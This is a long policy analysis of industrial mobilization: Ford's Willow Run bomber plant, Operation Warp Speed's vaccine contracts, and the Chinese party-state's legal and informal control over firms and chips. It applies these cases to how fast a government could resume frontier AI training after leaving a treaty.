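Ford's bomber plant at Willow Run, Michigan, took about three years to reach full output, even though it had government orders and the backing of the country's best-known mass producer. In the autumn of 1940 the Army Air Corps planned a group of factories to build the B-24 Liberator, a heavy bomber designed by Consolidated Aircraft. Companies signed the contracts in February and March 1941, according to History of War's *Liberator Production Pool*. SlashGear's *Which Planes Did Ford Make During WW2* reports that Ford started construction that March, though some accounts date the start to 1940. Henry Ford refused government financing for the plant, so his company built it, sold it to the government and leased it back.

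The first Ford-built Liberator left the line in September 1942, about eighteen months after construction began. The museum The Henry Ford gives these figures, the last of them from The Henry Ford's *Willow Run Bomber Plant*:

| Period | Bombers built |
|---|---|
| All of 1942 | 56 |
| January 1943 | 37 |
| February 1943 | 70 |
| March 1943 | 96 |
| April 1943 | 146 |
| April 1944 | 453 |

The museum describes output rising steadily through 1943, which is hard to reconcile with History of War's total of 1,315 complete aircraft by the end of that year. If both sets of figures measure the same thing, output from May to December averaged about 114 aircraft a month, fewer than in April. In September the Army Air Forces' procurement command suggested that the government take over the factory.

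Design changes caused much of the trouble. Ford's methods depended on a fixed design and expensive tooling, so every change the military wanted meant altering the line. Many early bombers were obsolete when they were finished, and they went to training units. The plant also had trouble keeping workers. It was nearly an hour's drive from Detroit, gasoline and tires were rationed, and the first dormitory did not open until February 1943. In one month Ford hired 2,900 workers and lost 3,100.

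Willow Run did not reach a rate of about one bomber per working hour until April 1944, 37 months after construction began. History of War puts the plant's peak later, in August, at 428 aircraft. In September, when Ford was planning for 650 a month, the government cut its order because it wanted the more advanced B-29.

Consolidated, which already knew the airplane, needed less time to improve. Its San Diego factory cut the labor spent on each B-24 from 24,800 hours at the start of 1943 to 14,500 a year later. Experience with the product seems to have helped more than experience with mass production in general, at least at first.

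### Who deserves credit for the speed

Arthur Herman's *Freedom's Forge* (2012) gives much of the credit to American business. Herman argues that executives such as William Knudsen, who left General Motors to help run the defense effort, got results by giving companies large orders and letting them choose their methods. Car makers did know how to divide complicated work into simple tasks, organize suppliers and train newcomers. But even Herman accepts that the Controlled Materials Plan solved an important problem by tying metal supplies to military orders.

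The historian Mark Wilson argues in *Destructive Creation* (2016) that such accounts leave out the state. The government paid for and owned much of the new plant, and its officers closely supervised the contractors. Wilson also describes how business groups campaigned during the war to have free enterprise credited with the results.

Public money seems to have mattered most at the start, when companies would not risk their own money on factories that could be worthless after the war. Once a plant existed, its output depended more on managers and workers. Willow Run needed both the money and the people, and its first two years went slowly despite government orders and Ford's methods.

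### Did factories become more productive?

Economists also disagree about how efficiently the converted factories worked. They measure efficiency with total factor productivity, or output per combined unit of labor and capital. If a plant doubles its output by doubling its workers and machines, its productivity has not changed.

Field (2023), in *The decline of US manufacturing productivity between 1941 and 1948*, calculated this measure for manufacturing as a whole. It fell by 1.4 percent a year from 1941 to 1948, by 3.7 percent a year from 1941 to 1944 and by 5.1 percent a year from 1941 to 1945. Compounded, these rates put productivity about 9 percent below its 1941 level in 1948 and about 19 percent below it in 1945. The comparison with 1948 is more reliable because factories were again making mostly civilian goods, while the wartime figures depend on the prices assigned to tanks and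 bombers, which were not sold on an open market.

*The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II* identifies the sudden change in what factories made as the main cause, and Japan's capture of almost all natural rubber supplies by April 1942 as another. Workers and managers could no longer use skills they had built up on older products. A book review on Bunk, a history website, quotes Field as saying that shortages and hoarding also left capacity idle at times.

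Ilzetzki's *Learning by Necessity* (2024) reached a more favorable result using newly digitized records of individual aircraft production lines. The military might have sent more orders to plants that were already improving, so simply comparing orders with productivity would be misleading. Ilzetzki therefore used shifts in demand between aircraft with different strategic roles. When the military wanted more heavy bombers, for example, orders rose at bomber plants for reasons unrelated to how well each was run.

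Higher demand raised productivity. In July 2021 slides on an early version of the study, Ilzetzki estimated the gain at 0.2 percent for each 1 percent increase in demand. Most of the gain came from plants with little spare capacity, which improved their methods, sent work to outside suppliers and reduced absenteeism. Plants with spare capacity mostly used more of it.

The two findings can both be true because Field compares manufacturing before and after the switch to arms, while Ilzetzki measures how aircraft lines responded to demand once they were running. The economist Simon Kuznets estimated that war industries in early 1943 were about 75 percent as efficient as comparable civilian industries in 1939. A plant whose workers had learned enough to raise its efficiency from 50 to 75 percent of the civilian level would still have lowered the average for manufacturing. Conversion under emergency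 orders can therefore produce much more of what the government wants while using labor and machines less efficiently, and the learning comes only with repeated production.

### From car plants to data centers

The wartime conversion worked because cars and weapons needed many of the same tools and skills. Making advanced chips requires ASML's lithography machines and process knowledge that took years to accumulate, and converting a car plant would supply neither. Large transformers are somewhat closer to ordinary heavy industry, but they need special electrical steel, heavy test equipment and experienced winders. To make more of either product, a government would probably have to expand a specialized plant or build one, as with Willow Run, and wait for its workers to learn.

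A data center already serving users is more like the wartime truck industry. In Landon-Lane and Rockoff's monthly data, combat and motor vehicles were the only munitions category whose growth did not change sharply after Pearl Harbor. They note that the Army could take trucks straight from civilian production lines, without new factories or full conversion. A government could move AI chips from answering questions to training with new software and a change of customer, as long as the network connecting the chips was fast enough.

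Tax relief, public factories and orders from Britain and France gave the United States a head start of a year or more before it entered the war. A treaty that left large data centers running commercial models would preserve a similar advantage, because paying users would keep the sites powered and the operators employed. That advantage would be lost if a treaty destroyed the chips and closed the factories that make them.

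## How Operation Warp Speed bought time with money

The Defense Plant Corporation paid for arms factories before anyone knew whether the country would go to war. In 2020 the American government applied the same principle to vaccines. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) and the Defense Department launched Operation Warp Speed on May 15 and paid companies to manufacture COVID-19 vaccines while trials were still under way. The program aimed to produce 300 million doses, with the first available by January 2021, according to *Operation Warp Speed* (2021), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorized the first vaccine for emergency use on December 11, 2020, and vaccinations began three days later.

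### Leaders, candidates and budget

BioCentury's *Slaoui on Warp Speed's successes, limitations and lessons* (2021) describes Moncef Slaoui, a pharmaceutical industry veteran, as Operation Warp Speed's scientific adviser and co-leader. General Gustave Perna of the Army ran operations. In an interview published by the Pulitzer Center, Slaoui said that before taking the job he mainly wanted to know whether anyone would interfere with it. HHS had the medical knowledge, but its contracting staff had little experience with the DPA, so the Defense Department signed many of the contracts on its behalf.

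The program spread its money over several vaccine platforms, which are general methods of provoking an immune response that developers can adapt to different diseases. *Developing Safe and Effective Covid Vaccines* (2020), by Slaoui and his colleague Hepburn, sets out the original plan to back two candidates on each of four platforms (excerpted in gutsandgrowth's blog post *Operation Warp Speed Strategy*). The government eventually bought doses of six candidates on three platforms. Moderna and the partnership of Pfizer and BioNTech used messenger RNA, which instructs cells to make a piece of the virus. Janssen, part of Johnson & Johnson, and AstraZeneca used a harmless virus as a carrier. Novavax and the partnership of Sanofi and GSK made a viral protein directly.

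Backing several vaccine candidates makes it more likely that at least one will work. If each of six candidates had an independent 30 percent chance, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.7⁶, or about 88 percent. Two vaccines on the same platform might fail for the same reason, so using different platforms brings the real odds closer to this figure.

By the end of 2020 the two departments had committed about $13 billion, and by mid-March 2021 at least $20 billion. Some economists think they should have spent much more. *Covid-19 vaccine supply chains and the Defense Production Act* (Bown 2022) cites a model in which the best policy was to back 27 vaccine candidates and spend more than three times what the government spent in 2020.

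### Why companies normally wait

Most vaccine trials fail, so companies usually invest in large-scale manufacturing only after the last trial has succeeded. Suppose a factory costs $1 billion and the vaccine has a 30 percent chance of working. A company that builds during the trial has a 70 percent chance of losing the $1 billion, an expected loss of $700 million. Building early makes sense only if the extra months of sales from a working vaccine are worth more than about $2.3 billion.

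A government calculates differently because it also counts the deaths and lost output that an earlier vaccine would prevent. The pandemic was costing the world economy trillions of dollars, so even a factory that would probably go to waste could be a good investment.

Companies also worry about the price, because once they have paid for research and a factory, the government can push it down to little more than the cost of making each dose. A company that expects this invests too little from the start. A binding promise to buy at an agreed price reduces that worry.

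### The ordinary and the compressed schedule

If a company builds its factory after the trials, the stages simply add up:

`T = t_research + t_trials + t_factory + t_approval`

If it builds during the trials, only the longer of those two stages counts:

`T = t_research + max(t_trials, t_factory) + t_approval`

The table compares an illustrative ordinary schedule with Moderna's in 2020. Moderna's figures run from the publication of the virus's genetic sequence on January 11 to the authorization of its vaccine on December 18.

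| Stage | Ordinary schedule, illustrative | Moderna, 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Research and animal tests | 12 months | 2 months |
| Early trials (phases 1 and 2) | 18 months | 4½ months |
| Review before the large trial | 6 months | during the early trials |
| Large trial (phase 3) | 18 months | 4 months |
| Manufacturing scale-up | 12 months | during the trials |
| FDA review | 12 months | ½ month |
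| Total | 78 months | 11 months |

Six and a half years is not an extreme figure for an ordinary vaccine schedule. According to BioCentury, when Slaoui promised a vaccine by the end of 2020, skeptics noted that nobody had developed one against a new pathogen in under four years.

Paying for early manufacturing accounts for only 12 of the 67 months saved in this comparison. Its main effect was to have millions of doses ready soon after FDA authorization. Most of the other savings came from changes to research, trials and review. One company told GAO that it studied its phase 2 results for three weeks before moving to phase 3, instead of the usual six months. Every company that had started phase 3 by January 2021 did so before completing phase 1. At least half had started human trials before finishing certain animal studies. Simunaci reports in *Road to COVID-19 vaccine is fast, safe* that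 Slaoui's team had decided which steps it could accelerate and which it should not.

The phase 3 trials also finished quickly because the virus was spreading fast. Researchers have to wait until enough participants fall ill to compare the vaccinated and unvaccinated groups, and in late 2020 that took only a few months. Emergency authorization also saved time because the FDA accepted a median of two months of safety follow-up instead of the usual six or more.

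### What each kind of contract contributed

The production awards each covered an initial 100 million doses. GAO's *COVID-19* (2021), an April review of vaccine supply, gives their values and terms:

| Company | Award | Value | When the government would pay | Emergency authorization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer | July 2020 | $1.95 billion | on delivery, after authorization | December 11, 2020 |
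| Novavax | July 2020 | $1.6 billion | at production milestones | none by end of 2021 |
| Sanofi | July 2020 | $1.8 billion | at production milestones | none by end of 2021 |
| Moderna | August 2020 | $1.2 billion | at production milestones | December 18, 2020 |
| Janssen | August 2020 | $1 billion | at production milestones | February 27, 2021 |
| AstraZeneca | October 2020 | $1.2 billion | at production milestones | none by end of 2021 |

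Pfizer's deal was a pure advance purchase agreement. The government promised to pay $19.50 a dose, but only for doses that Pfizer delivered after the FDA had authorized the vaccine. The promise gave Pfizer a guaranteed customer but left it with the risk of failure.

Moderna, a young company that had never sold a product, needed cash earlier. In April 2020 HHS awarded it $430 million for trials and development. The August contract paid Moderna as it met production milestones, whether or not the FDA had authorized the vaccine. Moderna would also earn a bonus of $3 a dose, on top of the $12.25 price, if it won authorization by the end of January 2021. The government took on much of Moderna's potential losses, but it could limit its own by canceling the contract if the vaccine failed.

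The agreements with Pfizer and AstraZeneca were other transaction agreements, which leave more terms open to negotiation than ordinary contracts. The government adapted the terms of the six awards to what each company needed and would accept. For example, five companies, all but Pfizer, agreed to license their vaccine formula and manufacturing knowledge to another producer if they made a business decision to stop. Defense officials doubted that this clause would help much, because the new producer would still need the right facilities and expertise.

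Priority ratings helped the companies get equipment and materials. By December 2020 the government had rated 18 supply contracts for vaccine companies, and most manufacturers told GAO that the ratings had kept their supplies coming. Pfizer refused a rating in July. It later had trouble getting materials, possibly because suppliers were filling its rated competitors' orders first, and asked for help. Fortune (2021) reports that Pfizer's second contract, signed on December 22, gave it priority for raw materials and spare parts.

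Pfizer's success makes it hard to say how much time federal money saved. Its vaccine was the first authorized in the United States, yet it was the only company in the portfolio that took no federal development money. Pfizer spent $150 million making room in its own factories, partly by moving production of other medicines to contractors. But it had a $1.95 billion American order, and its partner BioNTech received €475 million from the European Union and the German government. The case for paying early is stronger for Moderna, which had no commercial factory and little money to build one.

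### Late doses and scarce inputs

Slaoui had predicted a few hundred million doses by the end of 2020, which BioCentury calls too optimistic by an order of magnitude. By January 31, 2021, Pfizer and Moderna had released 63.7 million doses, about 32 percent of the 200 million they had contracted to provide by the end of March. Weekly output then rose from an average of 8 million doses before mid-February to 24 million between late February and late March. By March 29, Pfizer, Moderna and Janssen had together released 226 million doses.

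Factories could not get everything they needed even with the government's help. At one plant, staff waited 4 to 12 weeks for items that before the pandemic had shipped within a week. Plants able to fill and seal vials were scarce, as were experienced production managers. The Army Corps of Engineers oversaw construction projects, and the State Department sped up visas for technicians who could install foreign equipment. The Defense Department lent 16 people to two plants as quality-control staff.

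One of these plants belonged to Emergent BioSolutions, a contractor that HHS had been paying since 2012 to keep capacity in reserve for emergencies. The plant made the active ingredient for both the Janssen and AstraZeneca vaccines. In March 2021 it had to stop production for four months because of poor manufacturing practices. According to Bown, companies reportedly had to destroy about 195 million Janssen and 105 million AstraZeneca doses because they were contaminated or had expired. Merck agreed to make the Janssen ingredient at a factory in North Carolina, but that factory needed refitting and produced nothing in 2021.

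American production also lost its early lead. The European Union overtook the United States in total doses in May 2021, and India did in June, counting only the vaccines of Pfizer, Moderna, Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca. Bown argues that Washington could have written new contracts to expand capacity for the rest of the world. The DPA may also have worsened shortages, because suppliers could not charge more for rated orders and so had less reason to expand.

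### The cost to other manufacturers

A rated order takes materials or factory time from someone else. In December 2020 Catalent, which filled vials for Moderna and Janssen, had to break its contract with Horizon Therapeutics, which makes the thyroid eye disease drug Tepezza. Officials told GAO that vaccine ratings were beginning to crowd out producers of other medicines, including the seasonal flu vaccine. HHS replied that worldwide demand, not the DPA, was the main cause of the shortages. In June 2021 the government removed the ratings for the AstraZeneca, Novavax and Sanofi vaccines. FreightWaves' *US removes Defense Production Act ratings for some vaccines* predicted that the change would have little effect.

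Customers with priority ratings also competed with each other. GAO's *COVID-19* (2021), a December review of the DPA, counts 73 priority ratings for medical goods by September 2021, including 25 for supplies such as ventilators and N95 respirators. Both products need meltblown fabric, and more than ten companies with ratings were trying to buy it at once. The ratings could not determine which company came first, so HHS officials had to help them find other suppliers and other ways of making the fabric.

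The government also spent about $3.1 billion on 60 projects to expand production, only six of which used the DPA. American companies already made most of the N95 respirators the country used before the pandemic, and they raised monthly output from 46 million in March 2020 to 281 million by May 2021. Nitrile gloves came almost entirely from abroad, so making them at home meant creating an industry. Those projects began in mid-2021, and agencies did not expect them to reach full output until September 2024, about three years later.

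### How much of this would work for AI

The breakout formula assumes that the government obtains chips, prepares a site and gathers a team at the same time. Companies might not do this on their own. A data-center owner could hesitate to build before the chips were certain, or fear that a new treaty would soon close the site. In the invented example from the opening section, doing the steps one after another would take 33 months instead of 24. A government promise to buy computing time, or to pay for the site whatever happened to the chips, could therefore save up to nine months.

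Money would help less after that, because the remaining delay comes from physical work. Paying a turbine maker more does not immediately give it another production line, and a chip factory needs months to process each batch of wafers. A purchase commitment can persuade manufacturers to expand, but judging by the glove projects, new capacity can take a long time to arrive.

A government could avoid part of the queue by ordering equipment long before it needed it. If a treaty allowed it, the government could buy transformers and turbines while the treaty was still in force and keep them ready at a site. But nine years of government support for reserve capacity at Emergent's plant did not ensure that the plant could produce safely at full scale. A reserve data center would need regular use and a working staff to be dependable.

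Backing several candidates at once would also be harder with AI. Vaccine companies competed for some materials, but most could use different factories, whereas AI laboratories would draw on the same limited stock of chips. If the government divided 100,000 chips equally among four laboratories, a training run that takes 145 days on the whole cluster would take each of them roughly 580 days. The government would do better to prepare several sites, rather than back several laboratories, and send the chips to whichever site got power first.

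The vaccine program also started with much of the knowledge it needed. In 2013, the Pentagon's research agency had awarded Moderna up to $24.6 million for work on messenger RNA. All six companies told GAO that earlier work on their platforms had helped them, and one had done more than ten animal safety studies on the platform it used. An AI program would have a similar start if a treaty had left experienced teams running large models. If the treaty had banned research on training for a decade, much of that experience would be out of date, and the government would have to pay people to relearn the work before it could save time by overlapping stages of it.

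## How the Chinese party-state directs firms, utilities and builders

Operation Warp Speed relied mostly on contracts, because private companies owned the vaccines and most of the factories. The Chinese government, by contrast, owns most of the electricity grid, the main telecom operators and the largest construction companies, and the Communist Party chooses the people who run them. But private companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, DeepSeek and Huawei have many of the chips and most of the experienced researchers that a frontier training run needs. China's speed in a breakout would depend partly on whether the party could direct those companies as readily as it directs a utility.

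### From the Politburo to a building site

The Politburo Standing Committee, a handful of party leaders under Xi Jinping, makes China's most important decisions. In 2023 the party created a Central Science and Technology Commission to carry out its technology policy. The whole science ministry now serves as the commission's executive office, according to *Securing the AGI Laurel* by Barath Harithas of CSIS, a Washington think tank. Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang heads both the commission and a separate semiconductor group, which approves mergers and funds research at private companies working on "bottleneck technologies".

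Suppose the Standing Committee decided to leave a treaty and train a frontier model on 100,000 chips in Inner Mongolia. The commission would set the task and probably choose a laboratory to lead it. The National Development and Reform Commission, the government's planning agency, would approve the site and arrange its power supply with the grid company. The industry ministry, which oversees telecom operators and electronics makers, would look for chips. The regional government would find land, and local officials would issue the permits. In principle, all of this could start in the same week, because party members run every office involved.

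These officials learn their superiors' priorities from five-year plans before they receive specific orders. The plan for 2026 to 2030, *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年规划纲要* (2026), has one chapter on supplying computing power, algorithms and data efficiently, and another on applying digital and intelligent technology throughout the economy. In March 2026 Li Hongzhong, a vice-chairman of the legislature's Standing Committee, presented a draft law on making and carrying out such plans. His speech, 李 (2026), *关于《中华人民共和国国家发展规划法（草案）》的说明*, cites Xi's view that five-year plans help the country concentrate its strength on big undertakings. An ambitious provincial official who reads the chapter on computing power may start building data centers without waiting for an order.

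The chain of command works less smoothly when officials disagree. A ministry and a province have the same rank, so neither can give the other a binding order, and a dispute over where to put a data center may have to go to the State Council, China's cabinet. Local governments also compete for prestigious projects and sometimes back bad ones. A district of Wuhan supported HSMC, a company that planned a chip factory costing nearly $20 billion but had no record of making chips. HSMC closed in 2021 without having produced chips commercially.

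Centralizing power does not always solve the problem. The science ministry took over work from 15 other state bodies in 2018, and Harithas writes that the administrative load overwhelmed it until a 2023 reform moved much of that work elsewhere. He expects Ding's two posts to keep the new commission from becoming a mere coordinator of rival agencies. That seems plausible for one urgent project with Xi's personal backing, but less certain for a program of dozens of sites in which many provinces and ministries would have a stake.

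### State-owned utilities and builders

The central government owns China Mobile, China State Construction Engineering and State Grid, which delivers electricity to most of the country. The party's Organization Department controls the top appointments at about fifty of the largest state companies. Their chairmen typically hold the same rank as vice ministers, and some later move into government posts. Each company's party committee discusses major decisions before they reach the board.

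A chairman in this position has little reason to refuse an order to connect a data center, because refusing could end his career and building a substation at a loss does him no personal harm. He can still bargain over who pays and ask for a larger budget while the crews are already at work. An American utility would want a contract before starting work, and perhaps a regulator's approval to recover the cost from its customers.

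The state telecom operators also own large data centers, so Beijing would have some chips without asking private companies for them. However, the staff with the most experience in frontier training would still work elsewhere.

### How officials reach private AI companies

Private companies have party committees too, because Chinese law requires companies to let party members organize. These committees give officials a regular contact inside the company and a way to learn what it is doing, but they usually do not choose the chief executive or approve the budget.

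Special management shares usually amount to about 1 percent of a subsidiary, but they give the state a formal vote and rights well beyond the size of the stake. In 2021 a company partly owned by a fund linked to the internet regulator bought 1 percent of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and gained the right to appoint one of its three directors. Officials introduced these shares mainly to supervise news and other online content, and nobody has publicly tested whether a single director could redirect a company's chips.

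Licenses probably give officials more leverage. A company must register a chatbot with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering it to the public, so the regulator can hold up a company's main product by delaying approval. State banks also supply credit, local governments supply land, and public bodies buy cloud services, though how much these matter varies by company. DeepSeek was funded by its founder's hedge fund in its early years, so credit gave officials little leverage over it then.

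Officials give many instructions by telephone or in meetings, with no written record. A Chinese company would find such an instruction hard to challenge in court, whereas Anthropic sued within weeks when the Pentagon labeled it a supply-chain risk. Informal orders save time at the start, but they can be vague, and a manager who isn't sure how far an instruction goes may do too much or wait to see what competitors do.

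### State money for chips

The state also directs the semiconductor industry as an investor. The National Integrated Circuit Industry Investment Fund, usually called the Big Fund, buys shares in chipmakers and their suppliers, including SMIC, China's leading contract chip manufacturer. The finance ministry and state banks are among its main shareholders. Its first two rounds, in 2014 and 2019, had about 139 billion and 204 billion yuan. The third, set up in May 2024, has registered capital of 344 billion yuan, or about $47.5 billion. That is more than three times what Congress has appropriated for Defense Production Act activities since fiscal year 2020, although shareholders pay in the capital over several years.

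Like purchases under Title III of the American act, these investments pay for factories that private investors might consider too risky. They would help most if the chips had been destroyed under a treaty. Well-connected managers can also use the fund for their own benefit. In 2022 anti-corruption investigators detained several people who had run it, including its former president, Ding Wenwu.

### The National Defense Mobilization Law

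China also has laws that let the state compel companies openly. The broadest is the National Defense Mobilization Law, which the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress (NPC), China's legislature, adopted in 2010. NPC Observer's *NPCSC Session Watch* (2026) lists a revision on the agenda for the committee's late April 2026 session, and the committee adopted it on August 28. The revised law has 82 articles and took effect on October 1, according to China Daily's *China revises defense mobilization law to boost security, modernize capabilities* (2026). The American bill to renew the Defense Production Act was still pending in Congress then.

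The original text of the NPC Standing Committee's *National Defense Mobilization Law of the People's Republic of China* (2010) lets the committee decide whether to mobilize, after which the president issues a decree. If a direct threat requires immediate measures, the State Council and the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, can take them before the committee decides, reporting to it at the same time. The committee would be very unlikely to block mobilization, since its legislative plan for 2026, *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026), places all its lawmaking under the party's leadership.

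The revision adds "development interests" to the interests that mobilization may protect. *China-Taiwan Update, September 4, 2026* (2026), from the Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, suggests that Beijing could now use the law without a war. The 2010 law already allowed this if national security was threatened. But the new wording would make it easier to treat a technological race after a failed treaty as grounds for mobilization.

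The draft that the Standing Committee considered in April, *中华人民共和国国防动员法(修订草案)* (2026), would require companies with military production tasks to keep reserves of equipment, materials, technology, data and software. Once the state has mobilized, their suppliers would have to serve them before other customers. Ministries would also have to arrange for other organizations to lend these companies technology and staff. The final law has two more articles and some different wording, so these details may have changed.

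Governments at the county level and above may requisition civilian facilities, equipment and premises if reserves cannot meet the need in time. The army, the armed police or the militia must make the request, so a civilian laboratory that wanted another company's data center would need one of them to ask for it. The local government registers the property and gives the owner a receipt. It must return the property in its original working order after use and pay "fair and reasonable" compensation for direct losses. The draft exempts household necessities, homes and the essentials of care institutions, but not data centers. Companies that refuse face fines and forced compliance.

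| | China, April 2026 draft | United States, Defense Production Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | the Standing Committee; in urgent cases, the State Council and the Central Military Commission | the President, or a department he has authorized |
| Putting government orders first | only after the state has mobilized | at any time, for national defense |
| Private data centers | requisition, with return and compensation | rated orders for computing services |
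| Engineers | ministries arrange for other organizations to lend staff | the act excludes employment contracts |

China's legal powers reach further than those of the United States, particularly over people and property. But the main ones depend on a decision to mobilize, and announcing it by presidential decree would alarm foreign governments and reveal a breakout that Beijing might prefer to hide. Chinese leaders would therefore probably start with informal instructions and use the law only against companies that resisted.

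The revised law also allows expropriation. In Chinese law, requisition normally means temporary use, while expropriation transfers ownership. The Institute for the Study of War describes expropriation as replacing requisition, but China Daily and Datenna's *What to know about China's 2026 National Defense Mobilization Law* (2026) list both. Temporary use of the chips would be enough for a training run, which lasts months.

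Foreign analysts largely agree on the direction of the revision. Hoffman, in *Draft Law Would Exploit Tech for National Mobilization*, argues that the law treats AI models such as Moonshot's Kimi K3 as assets the state can mobilize. Datenna, which sells screening of Chinese companies, interprets a new article on data as letting the state collect whatever mobilization data it wants from any Chinese entity. That interpretation may go too far, because the April draft had only one sentence on the subject, under which the state would set up a data service system suited to mobilization. Much therefore depends on rules that officials have yet to write.

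### Finding out what there is to mobilize

To requisition chips, officials have to know who has them and whether they work. The April draft requires governments to survey the country's mobilization potential and keep the results up to date. It provides for fines on companies that submit false or incomplete figures and for disciplinary action against officials who forge them. After mobilization, the mobilization offices could also gather figures directly if the usual statistics were hard to get.

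Lawmakers have reason to worry about false reports. In 2017 the governor of Liaoning admitted that local governments in the province had falsified their fiscal figures for several years. An official who has boasted of a full data center is unlikely to report that half its chips are idle or broken. If Beijing planned the 145-day training run in the example around 100,000 chips but found only 70,000 usable, the run would take about 207 days, or longer if engineers had to redesign the cluster.

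Drones are a recent example of industrial capacity that the army may not be able to use. Chinese manufacturers hold around 70 percent of the world's production capacity, but researchers at the Beijing Institute of Technology estimated that they could meet only 60 percent of the country's wartime demand for drones. Domino Theory's *New Law Prepares Chinese Society for Wartime Crisis* reports that a Beijing defense think tank blames most of the gap on the difficulty of mobilizing civilian firms. Officials would find AI chips easier to mobilize in one respect. Large clusters are few and use a lot of electricity, so the grid company's meters would show roughly how heavily each one was being used.

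### The National Intelligence Law

Foreign governments cite the National Intelligence Law of 2017 more often than the mobilization law when they warn against Chinese technology companies. Article 7 requires organizations and citizens to support and cooperate with state intelligence work. Article 14 lets intelligence agencies request that cooperation, and Article 17 lets them requisition vehicles, communications equipment and buildings, with compensation for losses.

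An agency could use the law to ask a company for data about foreign users, or perhaps for model weights, but could not easily use it to organize a training program, which is mainly production work. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, said in 2019 that he would refuse to spy on customers for Beijing. But Chinese courts are not independent of the party, so a company that refused could not safely appeal.

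### Civil-military fusion on paper and in contracts

Civil-military fusion is the policy of making civilian companies, research and infrastructure usable by the armed forces, and military ones usable by civilians. The effort began in 1978, when Deng Xiaoping encouraged military factories to make civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced the present policy in 2007, and Xi has made it central to his defense program. It aims to give the armed forces access to civilian technology and to make the state arms companies compete with newcomers. Beijing has used the phrase less often in public in recent years, but the policy's goals have stayed much the same.

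For a long time the policy achieved little. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021) called it "primarily aspirational" and found that few private companies took part in defense projects. The South China Morning Post's *Why red tape is a bigger challenge than US* describes private firms becoming a real force in military procurement, though bureaucracy, corruption and American sanctions still hinder them.

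The best public evidence on AI comes from *Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025), a study for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). The researchers collected 2,857 notices of AI-related contracts that the People's Liberation Army, China's armed forces, published from January 2023 to December 2024. The notices name 1,560 winning organizations. The researchers looked more closely at the 338 that won two or more contracts, counting subsidiaries' contracts toward their parent organizations.

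Nearly three-quarters of the 338 were companies that reported no state ownership. They won 764 contracts, or about 27 percent of all the notices. That was more than either the state-owned companies or the research institutions won, but only about three contracts per company. Of the top 15 individual suppliers, 11 were still the old ones, state-owned companies and defense-linked research institutions. State conglomerates and their institutes also dominated by contract value, according to *How civilian tech is powering China's army to rival the US*, a summary of the study in the trade publication Army Recognition.

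McFaul and colleagues do not claim that fusion policy caused this pattern. Private companies have commercial reasons to bid, because a public contract can lead to subsidies and to more profitable work that the army does not advertise. The sample leaves out classified contracts, and some companies listed as private probably have undisclosed state ties.

The contracts are also small. The 2,090 notices with a stated value total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000 each and less than a fifth of the price of 100,000 H100s. The army was buying products such as language models, autonomous vehicles and logistics systems. It has learned to buy from private AI companies, which is useful, but lending the army a giant cluster for five months would burden a company far more than selling it software.

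### The order to stop buying Nvidia chips

Since 2025 Beijing has pressed AI companies to buy fewer Nvidia chips and more Chinese ones. The companies generally prefer Nvidia's chips and software, so this is the clearest recent test of Beijing's command over them.

In September 2025 the Cyberspace Administration told companies including Alibaba to stop testing Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D and cancel their orders, according to unnamed sources in Bloomberg's *China Tells Companies to Stop Buying Nvidia Chip With AI Uses* (2025). Nvidia had designed this workstation chip to stay within American export limits, and several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands. The order went further than officials' earlier "guidance" about another Nvidia chip, the H20. The order came days after Beijing found that Nvidia had violated antitrust law (Gordon, *Nvidia shares drop, China tech surges*, 2025), so officials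 may also have had the trade dispute with Washington in mind.

Companies obeyed the regulator's order within days. Engadget's *China reportedly bans tech companies from buying NVIDIA's AI chips* says that the regulator gave the order in the same week that the Financial Times broke the story, and that companies had already told their suppliers to stop work by then. No court or legislature was involved, and the regulator did not publish its decision.

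The companies gave up little by complying, though. *China Blocks Nvidia AI Chip Purchases*, a repost of Reuters reporting, describes demand for the RTX Pro 6000D as lukewarm, and some large companies had decided not to order it. The order was also narrower than the first reports suggested. Bloomberg's *China Tells Tech Cos to Stop Buying Nvidia AI Chips* (2025) was corrected after the Financial Times removed a reference to "all" Nvidia AI chips.

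Officials were more flexible about chips that companies badly wanted. In November 2025 the government reportedly told new data centers with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips, and told those in the early stages of construction to remove foreign chips. The order did not cover privately funded sites. Washington cleared sales of the stronger H200 in January 2026. Chinese customs officers reportedly held up the first shipments, and companies heard that they should buy only when necessary. By the end of the month, Beijing had reportedly approved large purchases by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent.

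The episode shows that regulators can stop a purchase very quickly. A breakout would require companies to take the harder step of handing over working chips and their best engineers, perhaps to a competitor. Regulators can easily check whether a company has canceled an order, but they would find it much harder to tell whether it had sent its best people or the ones it could spare.

### Command or negotiation

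Harithas expects Beijing to use strong central control to gather the chips a training run needs in one laboratory. He estimates that China would have about 4.6 million AI accelerators, the specialized chips used for AI, by the end of 2025, compared with 14.3 million in the United States. Giving one laboratory 100,000 would take only about 2 percent of China's stock, although many of the chips there are weaker than an H100. He bases his expectation on what a Chinese planner would want, and he gives no example of the government taking chips from one company for another.

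The contrary view is that the party gets most of what it wants from private companies by bargaining. The H200 approvals, the drone estimates and the commercial motives of the army's new suppliers all fit this view. Hoffman takes the state's legal powers very seriously but also thinks it is unclear whether Beijing could sustain mobilization without causing wider economic trouble.

The amount of bargaining would probably depend on how many things Beijing wanted at once. If Xi personally ordered one training run, few executives would argue openly, and the decision could become binding orders within days. Executives would instead bargain over details such as which chips their companies kept for customers and who would own the finished model. That could delay the run by weeks, which would be serious if the clusters were already installed.

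Heavier pressure also has drawbacks, as China found after its crackdown on technology companies from 2020 to 2022. In November 2020 regulators halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, two days before trading was due to start. They fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan the following April, opened an investigation of the ride-hailing company Didi days after its New York listing in mid-2021, and banned most for-profit tutoring in school subjects. The crackdown demonstrated the state's power over private business, but investors fled, Chinese technology companies lost more than a trillion dollars in market value, and founders became more cautious.

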